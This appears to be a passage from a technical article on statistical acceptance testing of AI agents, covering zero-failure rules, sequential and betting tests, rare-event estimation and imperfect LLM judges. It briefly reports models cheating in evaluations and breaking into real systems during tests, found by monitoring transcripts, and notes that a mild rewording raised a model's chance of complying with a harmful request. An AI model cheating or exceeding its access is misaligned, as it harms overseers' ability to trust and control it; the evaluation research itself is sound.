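| Wald's sequential test | about 72 on average at a true rate of 90%, 60 at 80% | Λ ≤ −2.944 |
| Betting test | about 82 on average at a true rate of 90% | wealth ≥ 20 |

A fixed-size test loses its error guarantee if the tester checks the results repeatedly as data arrives and can stop at any check. A two-sided test at the 5% level, applied after each fifth of the data, has a false positive rate of about 14%. A team that watches a dashboard and ships once the number looks good is also testing repeatedly, but with many more checks.

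### When no run fails

Limits on serious failures are usually close to zero, and the simplest evidence for them is a series of runs with no failure. An agent that fails with probability f gets through n independent runs without failing with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To limit f to 1% with 95% confidence, the shop needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07.

So 299 clean runs are enough. For any other small limit f, the number of clean runs needed is close to 3/f, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 clean runs, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million, at which point plain sampling is no longer practical.

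Like the 100-run test of the "decide" call, this rule rejects many good agents. Version A would pass only 9% of the time, and even an agent that fails once in a thousand runs has a 26% chance of being rejected. Allowing one failure in 473 runs gives the same assurance and accepts that second agent 92% of the time. The shop has to choose the plan beforehand, though. If it runs a second batch of 299 whenever an agent fails the first, an agent with a 1% failure rate has a nearly 10% chance of being accepted, up from 5%.

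Common advice is to use much smaller samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests running a task 10 to 50 times and comparing the raw pass rate with a threshold. The threshold is 0.8 for a task that should succeed 90% of the time, and 1.0 for a safety-critical one. With ten runs and a threshold of 0.8, an agent that succeeds on only 70% of runs passes the test 38% of the time. For the safety-critical task, 50 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5.8%, and ten such runs show that it is at most 26%.

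A clean record on single attempts is also weaker evidence about repeated ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of dangerous capabilities, in which success is the bad outcome. The evaluator splits a task into milestones and starts the agent from a prepared state at each one. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the evaluator can be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts.

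The difference arises because the risk grows at different rates with the number of attempts, B. If each of the four milestones has a small success probability s, the chance of finishing within B attempts is about Bs⁴ when a failure erases all progress and (Bs)⁴/24 when it erases none. Both results also assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state, an assumption the evaluation does not test.

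### AgentAssay's three verdicts

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing software, computes a 95% confidence interval for an agent's pass rate. It returns "pass" if the whole interval is at or above θ, "fail" if the whole interval is below θ, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With θ = 0.85, a 90% pass rate is inconclusive over 50 or 100 runs but a pass over 200. The pass at 200 runs depends on AgentAssay's use of the Wilson interval, an approximation whose lower bound is 85.06% in this case. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval has a lower bound of 84.98%, which would make the result inconclusive.

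After an inconclusive verdict, a tester may be tempted to add runs until the verdict changes, but this repeated checking makes a fixed-size test unreliable. AgentAssay therefore also offers Wald's test. Bhardwaj evaluated the software on three kinds of task with five models, in 7,605 trials that cost $227. Wald's test stopped after 22 trials on average, compared with 100 for the fixed-size test.

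But no agent failed a single run, so the 78% saving is for an agent that never fails. With α = 5% and β = 10%, a sequential test would need about 54 runs to distinguish an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time, while a fixed-size test would need about 100. Bhardwaj's worked example for these settings gives 109 runs for the fixed-size test and 52 or 34 for the sequential test, depending on the true success rate. His formulas actually give 190 for the fixed-size test and 54 for the sequential test at either rate, and the 190 comes from a formula for comparing two versions.

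Comparing two versions takes more runs. For the ticket-routing agent whose accuracy fell from 93% to 71%, Bhardwaj's formula for detecting a regression gives 48 runs of each version, again with error rates of 5% and 10%. For a fall from 93% to 91%, it gives about 3,150 runs of each.

One of AgentAssay's shortcuts looks unsafe. It can start Wald's test with a credit for good results from an earlier version of the agent. Bhardwaj bounds the resulting error rate by α times e to the power of the credit, and describes the increase as small for up to 20 earlier runs. With 20 clean runs and the 90% and 80% rates above, the credit is 2.36, so the bound rises from 5% to 53%. That credit also exceeds the acceptance limit of 2.25, so the new version would pass without being run.

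### How often the betting test accepts a bad agent

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often the betting test falsely accepts an agent, using simulated data. They generated 8,000 sequences of 500 independent outcomes with a pass rate of exactly 0.80, the rate to be ruled out, and counted how many sequences reached a wealth of 20 at any point. The false acceptance rate stayed within the 5% limit (β) for all six bet sizes they tried, five of which are shown in the table. The last column, calculated from the wealth formula, gives approximately how many runs the test needs, on average, to accept an agent that succeeds 90% of the time.

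| Bet size λ | False acceptances | Average runs before a false acceptance | Runs to accept a 90% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3125 | 3.87% | 246.3 | 116 |
| 0.625 | 4.71% | 84.0 | 82 |
| 0.875 | 4.47% | 40.2 | 121 |
| 1.125 | 4.41% | 19.1 | often never accepts |
| 1.2375 | 4.42% | 14.6 | often never accepts |

The stopping times in the third column are times to wrong acceptance, so a short one is no advantage. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat them as times to certification and conclude that a badly chosen bet can be 28 times slower than a good one. At λ = 1.2375, a single failure removes 99% of the wealth. The test accepts quickly after 14 straight passes and otherwise rarely accepts, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has at most a 30% chance of ever being accepted. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can split the starting wealth among several bets. For the same agent, splitting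 it equally among five bets takes at most about 44 more runs than using the best bet alone.

The runs need not be independent, but past results must never raise the chance of the next pass above q. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a counterexample in which one coin flip decides all the outcomes. Each run passes with probability one half, yet a test meant to rule out a rate of one half accepts half the time instead of 5% of the time. Something similar could happen with an agent, because some providers store the answer to a request and return it again. Bhardwaj says such caching also threatens AgentAssay's statistics, and recommends varying the seed and temperature between trials. But if the temperature varies, the shop is testing a mixture of agents instead of the one it plans to use.

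An acceptance is also permanent. In one check, the wealth crossed the limit at the 14th run, and the software kept the certificate through 340 failures in a row. Keeping it is consistent with the test's error rate, but a shop would want a separate alarm for such a run of failures.

AgentAssay and the betting test come from the same small group, Varun Pratap Bhardwaj and two co-authors. The measurements depend on this group's work, though the underlying theorems are much older and independent of it. Other researchers have applied sequential tests to language models for different purposes. *E-valuator* (2025) tests whether a run is heading for a wrong answer while it is still in progress, with a limit on false alarms.

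*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each input its own pass rate and compares ways to choose which input to run next. In its hardest simulated case, 95 of 100 inputs pass almost always, and the other five pass 93% of the time against a threshold of 95%. With error rates of 5%, a fixed-size test would need about 1,500 runs to tell 93% from 95% on a single input. Neither work measures how often an acceptance test accepts a bad agent, so an independent trial on real agents with known faults would be valuable.

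### Repeated runs are not fresh messages

The sample sizes above assume that each run is a new draw from the population the claim is about. Repeated runs of one message meet this assumption if the claim is about that message alone. If the claim is about damaged-goods messages in general, running 20 messages ten times each gives 200 runs but only 20 draws from the population of messages.

Suppose the agent always resolves 80% of messages and resolves the other 20% half the time, so that its overall rate is 90%. With m messages and r runs of each, the variance of the observed pass rate is

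σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mr),

where σ_b² is the variance of the pass rate between messages, here 0.04, and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same message, here 0.05. Treating 200 runs as independent gives a 95% margin of about ±4 percentage points. For 20 messages run ten times each, the correct margin is about ±9 points. No number of further runs on the same 20 messages would bring it below about ±8.8, whereas 200 different messages run once each would bring it to ±4.

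The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate. With r runs per message, it equals 1 + (r − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between messages. Here r is 10 and ρ is 0.04/0.09, so the design effect is 5 and the 200 runs give the same precision as 40 independent ones.

The effect on the zero-failure rule can be larger. If 30 random messages each pass ten times, the shop has 300 clean runs, but the agent might fail every time on some kinds of message and never on others. In that worst case, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1%.

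Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for a different kind of dependence, between consecutive runs on separately drawn tasks. The largest design effect among 19 combinations of agent and test condition was 1.15, which widens an interval by about 7%. This result is reassuring about drift during a test session, but it does not apply to repeats of one message.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats test questions as draws from a larger, unseen population and gives formulas for the resulting uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, similarly separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often compute the error from the spread of scores across questions. The resulting interval is valid for the wider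 population, and more trials per question can narrow it, but it is too wide for the fixed set.

How much repeats help depends on the task. NIST compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from one question to another. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, they varied more across repeats of the same question than from one question to another. Repeating questions would therefore be more informative for the logic set, and adding questions would be more informative for the table set. Testers can find out which kind of variation is larger from data with many repeats, such as the 80 trials per task used in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026). The paper's reference values, computed from all 80 trials, are still estimates.

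There is little official guidance on acceptance criteria for agents. In early 2026 NIST sought comments on a draft about benchmark testing, announced in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Executive Gov, the draft calls for evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors. A response from Princeton University, based on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, argues that accuracy alone is not enough and that reliability should be a separate objective. An international network of government bodies, including Britain's and Japan's, published further advice in July. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to balance the number of questions and trials against their budget, but it does not cover agent evaluations or how to interpret results.

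### What the runs cost

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a language model slows down statistical model checking. It uses a classic simulation of housing segregation, in which about 320 residents on a grid move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. In one version, a language model decides for a single resident which neighbours are similar. The statistical model checker MultiVeStA ran each version until the 95% interval for the share of satisfied residents was at most 0.1 wide at each of 60 steps.

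Each version needed only 20 simulations. These took about 2 seconds in total without the language model and 8,917 seconds, almost two and a half hours, with it. Each simulation with the language model included 61 model calls of about 7.3 seconds.

Twenty simulations were enough because each result was an average over about 320 residents. A pass/fail property varies much more from run to run, and getting an interval 0.1 wide can take up to 385 runs. At the measured speed of 446 seconds per simulation, the 299 runs required by the zero-failure rule would take 37 hours one after another, though a tester can run them in parallel.

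Blando and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions, but one resident can directly change the satisfied share by only 0.3 percentage points, far less than the width of the intervals. They chose the language model because it got all 24 preliminary checks right at temperature zero. Even if those checks had been independent, 24 successes would still leave an error rate of up to about 12% plausible.

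Money may be a tighter constraint than time for more complex agents. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 299 runs would cost roughly $1,500 to $4,500, and setting separate limits for three kinds of request would triple that. His own trials averaged only three cents each, but the models' replies were short, between 106 and 561 tokens on average.

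## Failures too rare to find by plain sampling

The zero-failure rule requires about 3/f clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below f, which becomes very expensive when f is small. The costs below use Bhardwaj's figures for his own short trials and for a complex agent.

| Tolerance | Clean runs needed | Cost at 3 cents a run | Cost at $5 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $90 | $15,000 |
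| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | $90,000 | $15 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | $90 million | $15 billion |

A shop that handles 100,000 tasks a day would need 30 days without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million, and 82 years to support a rate of one in a billion.

### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, of NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method can measure failure rates this low. They also considered two ways to reduce the testing required. The first is a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the failures that occur while engineers repair a program, then extrapolates. They found that it still needs far too much testing.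 The second is to run several separately written versions together. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 runs, they fail together once in ten billion. But experiments cannot confirm the independence, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

Finding and fixing faults is also weak evidence of reliability. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once every 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

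*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) similarly concludes that the requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. A clean record proves little about a longer future. If every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand, then after n clean runs, the probability that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a million clean runs, the next million have only about a 50% chance of all being clean.

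An agent could well fail less than once in a billion runs even if no one could show this by testing.

### What prior evidence can add

The usual reply is that testers usually know something about the system before they test it. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) analyse claims that an expert holds with a stated confidence. They expect expert judgement to remain part of the argument that critical software is dependable. A conservative tester can combine such a claim with test results by assuming the least favourable beliefs consistent with the claim.

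Suppose an engineer is 90% sure, before any testing, that the refund agent cannot pay the wrong customer, because control code checks the recipient. The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that the failure rate is just above the limit, b, where it is hardest to detect. By Bayes' rule, the engineer can be 95% sure that the rate is at most b after n clean runs if

0.1(1 − b)ⁿ / (0.1(1 − b)ⁿ + 0.9) ≤ 0.05.

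When b is one in a million, this takes about 750,000 clean runs instead of three million. The 95% here is a degree of belief about this agent, whereas a confidence level describes the test.

The saving depends on exactly what the engineer believes. If the engineer is 90% sure only that the failure rate is at most half the limit, the number of clean runs needed doubles to 1.5 million. If the engineer believes only that the rate is at most the limit, no number of clean runs is enough, because an agent exactly at the limit and one just above it produce the same results.

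The prior evidence must also be separate from the tests and apply to the current version of the agent, and the 90% must fairly reflect that evidence. A review of control code could meet these conditions. The same belief about a model's text is much harder to justify, since softmax gives every string a nonzero probability.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling runs an altered agent that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong customer in 10 of every million runs, 2 because it copies the wrong order number and 8 because it copies the wrong account number. The tester builds an altered version, called the proposal, that makes each mistake in 20% of runs.

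Every failure gets a weight, which is its probability under the agent divided by its probability under the proposal. The weight is 0.000002/0.2 = 0.00001 for a wrong order number and 0.000008/0.2 = 0.00004 for a wrong account number. In 1,000 runs sampled from the proposal, each mistake occurs about 200 times. The weights add up to 200 × 0.00001 + 200 × 0.00004 = 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 10 in a million. The standard error is about 5% of the rate. Plain sampling would need about 42 million runs for the same precision.

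In general, the estimate from N runs y₁, …, y_N of the proposal is

(1/N) Σ [p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)] × h(yᵢ),

where p and q are the probabilities of the run under the agent and the proposal, and h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average over many repetitions is correct as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the agent can.

A single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose that under a poor proposal, the agent copies the wrong order number in 40% of runs but the wrong account number in only 0.01%. The account mistake has a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs. If it doesn't appear, the estimate is about 2 in a million, a fifth of the true rate, with an apparent relative standard error of only 4%. Otherwise it usually appears once, with a weight of 0.08, and the estimate jumps to about 82 in a million. Plain sampling would probably find no failures in 1,000 runs, but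 the tester would at least know that the result was inconclusive.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

(μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here μ is the agent's failure rate, r is the proposal's failure rate, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different failures. For the good proposal above, χ² is 0.36. For the poor one it is about 2,560, which makes the true standard error about 250% of μ. Yang and colleagues stress that one cannot detect this problem from the weights in a sample, because the sample lacks the failures that would show it. Long outputs make the problem worse because the token weights multiply. A ratio of 1.01 per token grows to about 145 over 500 tokens.

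Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build proposal distributions by shifting a model's internal activations towards unsafe answers. To keep the importance weights moderate, they can mix in the original model's token probabilities or switch back to the original model partway through the answer. On 313 harmful requests, their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. They checked the estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request and excluded requests where none of those samples was harmful, so the comparison does not validate estimates of much smaller probabilities.

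In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples.

Yang and colleagues estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them. They tested over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish separately. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. But the estimates were rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

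Importance sampling can also change the inputs instead of the model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) draws more of the inputs likely to trigger a chosen output. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses systematic patterns in failures and reports relative standard errors of about 1% for models with error rates of 0.01% to 0.1%.

### Splitting

Splitting works without altering the agent. The tester chooses milestones that lead to a failure, saves the state whenever a run reaches one, and starts new runs from there. Suppose the failure is that an agent in a simulated shop refunds the same order twice. The payment system must first fail to reply, the agent must then resend the command without checking, and the system must accept both commands.

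- The tester makes 1,000 runs from the start, and the payment system fails to reply in 50 of them.
- The tester starts 20 new runs from each of those 50 states. In 20 of these 1,000 runs, the agent sends the command again.
- The tester starts 50 new runs from each of those 20 states, and 10 of these 1,000 runs end in a double refund.

The estimate is the product of the three proportions, 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 10 in a million. If the runs at each stage were independent, its standard error would be about 41% of the rate, and plain sampling would need about 600,000 runs to match that precision. But runs that start from the same saved state tend to resemble each other, which makes the estimate less precise. The estimate would also miss a double refund that bypasses the milestones, perhaps because the customer asks twice, so badly chosen milestones can be as misleading as a bad proposal.

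Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to prompts. They generate 1,000 random prompts, keep the 100 with the longest answers, and vary these to get a new set whose answers are all at least as long as the shortest answer among the 100. They repeat this until enough answers pass a target length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the shortest answers kept in the three rounds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens long, and about a third of the answers in the last set reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, in which plain sampling would have found about one such answer.

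The method needs no access to token probabilities. Eshra and colleagues compared it with plain sampling in four cases, and the average estimates agreed. But the prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a formula based on another model's vocabulary. Changing that other model altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

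### Bounds from the model's token probabilities

A tester who can read a model's token probabilities can add up the probabilities of whole outputs without having to sample them. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for a fixed prompt and a program that judges complete outputs. It builds a tree of possible outputs, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and tracks the total probability of acceptable, unacceptable and unfinished outputs. If these totals are 93%, 2% and 5%, the failure probability must lie between 2% and 7%. The tester can then reject the model at a tolerance of 1% and accept it at 10%, but needs to extend the tree further to decide at 5%.

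Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 adversarial prompts per task, with a tolerance of 10%. The counts below are totals across all five models.

| Task | Longest output | Rejected | Accepted | Undecided | Average model passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking email addresses | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 |
| Writing insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 |
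| Writing toxic text | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 |

On toxic text, BEAVER rejected 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. But that method, like BEAVER, requires certainty, so it counts only the exact probabilities of the distinct outputs it has drawn. An ordinary statistical test would probably do much better than that method, since three bad outputs in three runs are strong evidence against a 10% limit. Wadhwa and colleagues do not report a comparison with such a test.

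BEAVER is far from confirming very low failure rates. It stops when no unfinished output has a probability above a chosen cutoff. For insecure code on one model, lowering the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of passes per prompt from 219 to 6,126, but the average gap between its upper and lower bounds shrank only from 0.39 to 0.15. If that pattern continued, reaching a gap of one in a million would take about 25 further tenfold reductions in the cutoff, each requiring five to seven times as many passes as the last. BEAVER also discards improbable tokens and counts their probability as undecided. The discarded probability alone came to about 2% on the two longer tasks, so at these settings BEAVER would often be unable to confirm even that the failure rate is below 1%.

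Nazeri and colleagues search a similar tree only for harmful outputs. Their method favours branches that are both probable and close to a direction in the model's activations associated with harm. The total probability of the harmful outputs it finds is a proven lower bound on the model's probability of producing one, even if the direction is a poor guide, because any harmful outputs it misses would only raise the total. With about 1,000 generated tokens per test, plain sampling found no harmful output, while the search usually gave a bound above zero, ranging from about 10⁻³⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. Three of the four experiments used a crude test of harm, counting an output as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms.

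Like the results of Gross and colleagues' tool, these lower bounds can justify rejecting a model but never accepting it. The bound of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ would justify rejecting that model on that prompt at a tolerance of one in a million, using a tiny fraction of the runs that plain sampling would need. With a bound of 10⁻³⁴, the true probability could still be 10%, since the search covers only a small part of the tree. Acceptance requires an upper bound, which BEAVER provides. Wadhwa and colleagues gave their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method the same budget as BEAVER. It rejected fewer prompts than BEAVER on both tasks they tried and, as expected, accepted none.

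Both methods work on one fixed prompt at a time, but small changes to a prompt can greatly change the probability of failure. For one harmful request, Angell and colleagues estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² that Phi-4 would comply, which rose to 0.0015 after a mild rewording. Wadhwa and colleagues partly address this by drawing prompts at random from a defined set and computing a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share that BEAVER rejects. This reintroduces sampling error, and the result applies only to that set.

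Both methods also require the model's token probabilities, so a shop that uses a commercial model usually cannot run them. For an agent, the tree would have to branch on every reply from a customer or tool, and outputs would be much longer than 32 tokens.

### Forecasting rarer failures from common ones

Extrapolation needs fewer samples, but it relies on the observed pattern of failures continuing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each of a few hundred test queries triggers a bad output, then forecasts the highest such probability among many thousands of queries. Let Q(n) be the level that this probability exceeds for only one query in n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

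For example, suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold steps at the same ratio bring it to 4.1, so the worst query in 100,000 is forecast to produce a bad output about 1.7% of the time. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

The main experiments used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the data. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% within a factor of ten, the remaining 28% must have been off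 by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which won't be true if users adapt to the model. They also assume that ten points are enough to show the shape of the tail. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence or keyword, because it can be computed in a single pass through the model. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling to look for a keyword anywhere in the answer, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

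Angell and colleagues replace the exact sentence with their importance-sampling estimates, so the forecast covers any answer that the judge considers harmful. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and a forecast from 30% of the resulting prompts matched the other 70% well. But rewordings of the same request would usually fall on both sides of a random split, and the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. The experiment is therefore decent evidence for the new estimates, but it only weakly supports forecasting failures a thousand times rarer than those in the test.

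## Imperfect judges and unrepresentative tests

The sample sizes in the last two sections assume that the judge marks every run correctly and that the test inputs resemble those the agent will receive in use. Both assumptions often fail for language-model agents. Extra runs do not fix either problem, because they only make a biased estimate more precise.

### How a judge's mistakes change the failure rate

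Let f be the share of runs that really fail. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failed runs that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good runs that it flags by mistake. The share of all runs that it flags is then

r = f × TPR + (1 − f) × FPR.

For an agent that never fails, f is 0 and r equals FPR. A judge with a 2% false-positive rate therefore reports a failure rate of about 2% for a perfect agent. The zero-failure rule for a 1% tolerance requires 299 runs without a flag, which that agent would achieve only 0.2% of the time.

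Missed failures make the apparent failure rate too low. If a judge raises no false alarms but misses half of all failures, the apparent rate is half the true rate, so 299 runs without a flag show only that the true rate is at most about 2%.

Solving the equation for f gives

f = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that judge other models. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% flags 2.88% of runs. The corrected failure rate is 1%. But if the FPR is really 1.5%, the true failure rate is 1.6%, so a small error in the judge's estimated rates can change the verdict. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge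 Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable for weak judges, whose TPR and FPR are close together. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, it multiplies any error in r by five.

When f is 1%, fewer than a third of this judge's flags are real failures. Having people recheck every flagged run removes the false alarms but not the misses, so the result is a lower bound on the failure rate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its counts of cheating by models as lower bounds. Its staff revised their automated judge several times to reduce false alarms, then used examples of cheating that people had found to estimate how much the judge missed.

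When failures are very rare, almost every flag is false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access. The model Claude reviewed these and confirmed four incidents, and it found no others as serious. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out the set that contained it, and correcting for a judge's error rates does not fix that kind of omission.

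Some properties, such as whether a payment matches an order, can be checked without a language model as judge. Bhardwaj and colleagues score their agents entirely with fixed programs. A fixed program always gives the same verdict on the same output, although its rule may be wrong.

### The corrected threshold in *Noisy but Valid*

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build the correction into an acceptance test that allows for uncertainty about the judge. The test has five steps:

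1. People label a small random sample of runs, and the judge labels the same runs. Comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of TPR and FPR.
2. The judge alone labels a much larger sample and flags a share r of it.
3. The tester calculates the share that the judge would flag if the agent were exactly at the tolerance f₀. This is r₀ = f₀ × TPR + (1 − f₀) × FPR.
4. The tester subtracts a safety margin from r₀ to get the threshold

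   c = r₀ − z √[ r₀(1 − r₀)/n + f₀² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − f₀)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ].

5. The tester accepts the agent if r is below c.

Here n is the number of runs in the large sample, m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of failed and good runs that people labelled, and z is 1.645 for a 5% risk of accepting a bad agent. The three terms under the root are the variances due to the large sample, the TPR estimate and the FPR estimate.

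Suppose the tolerance is 25% and people label 120 runs. The judge flags 18 of the 20 runs they labelled as failed and 2 of the 100 they labelled as good, then labels 10,000 more runs. Then r₀ is 24%, and c is 20.7%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 21.2%. A test that used only the 120 human labels would require an observed failure rate of at most 18.5%, so the judge makes it easier for a good agent to pass. About 4% of the variance comes from the 10,000 judge labels and over two thirds from having only 20 labelled failures. Having people label more failures would therefore help much more than adding judge labels.

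Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a bad agent is at most 5% plus an error term, which shrinks as the square roots of n, m₁ and m₀ grow. They describe this as a guarantee for finite samples but do not give the size of the error term, which may not be small when people have labelled few failures. For example, if the judge catches all of ten labelled failures, the formula treats its TPR as exactly 100%. That result is also consistent with a TPR of 74%, in which case an agent that fails 1.35% of the time would appear to fail 1% of the time. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest exact Clopper-Pearson bounds as a future improvement.

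Their simulations used a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They also tested two small models that classify toxic comments, and the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model to safety-related questions, with larger Llama models as judges. Wrong acceptances stayed near or below 5%. The corrected test accepted more good agents than a test using only human labels when the judge was good, and fewer when the judge was poor. A version given the judge's exact error rates did best throughout.

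A rival method, prediction-powered inference, usually beat the corrected test too. It starts from the failure rate in the human labels and adds λ times the difference between the judge's flag rates on the large and small samples. If both samples come from the same population, the judge's mistakes cancel out on average. The tester can choose λ to minimise the variance, so with a useless judge λ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. Feng and colleagues defend their own test mainly by arguing that it shows how good the judge is.

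### When human labels alone do better

Feng and colleagues also derive when the judge is worth using. For large samples, the corrected test accepts more good agents than human labels alone if and only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [ f₀² TPR(1 − TPR)/f + (1 − f₀)² FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − f) ] / [ f(1 − f) ].

The left side is 0.77 for the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. The right side is 0.40 when the tolerance is 25% and the agent fails 15% of the time, so the judge helps. The right side rises to 4.2 when the tolerance is 1% and the agent fails 0.5% of the time, so the judge makes the test worse. In this second case, even a judge that caught every failure would need an FPR below about 0.5%, roughly the agent's failure rate, to be useful.

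Suppose the tolerance is 1%, the agent fails in 0.1% of runs, and people label 1,000 runs. Using only those labels, the shop can accept the agent if at most four runs failed, and this agent passes 99.6% of the time. With 10,000 judge labels and the corrected threshold, it passes only about half the time, even if the shop knows the TPR exactly, because the judge's 2% false alarm rate is much larger than the 0.1% failure rate. For strict tolerances, a shop is probably better off spending its money on human labels or on a judge written in code.

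Reusing the judge's error rates for another agent takes less work but is riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this assumes the rates stay the same. If the FPR is 2% for the old agent but 1% for a new one that writes more clearly, and the new agent fails 1.1% of the time, correcting with the old FPR will give it a failure rate of zero.

### Lumos: the input distribution as part of the specification

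A failure rate also depends on which inputs the tester chose. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language that makes this choice explicit. A Lumos specification is a program that draws a random input, runs the system on it, and returns 1 if the behaviour was acceptable and 0 if not. The software runs this program n times independently and computes a confidence interval for the probability of acceptable behaviour.

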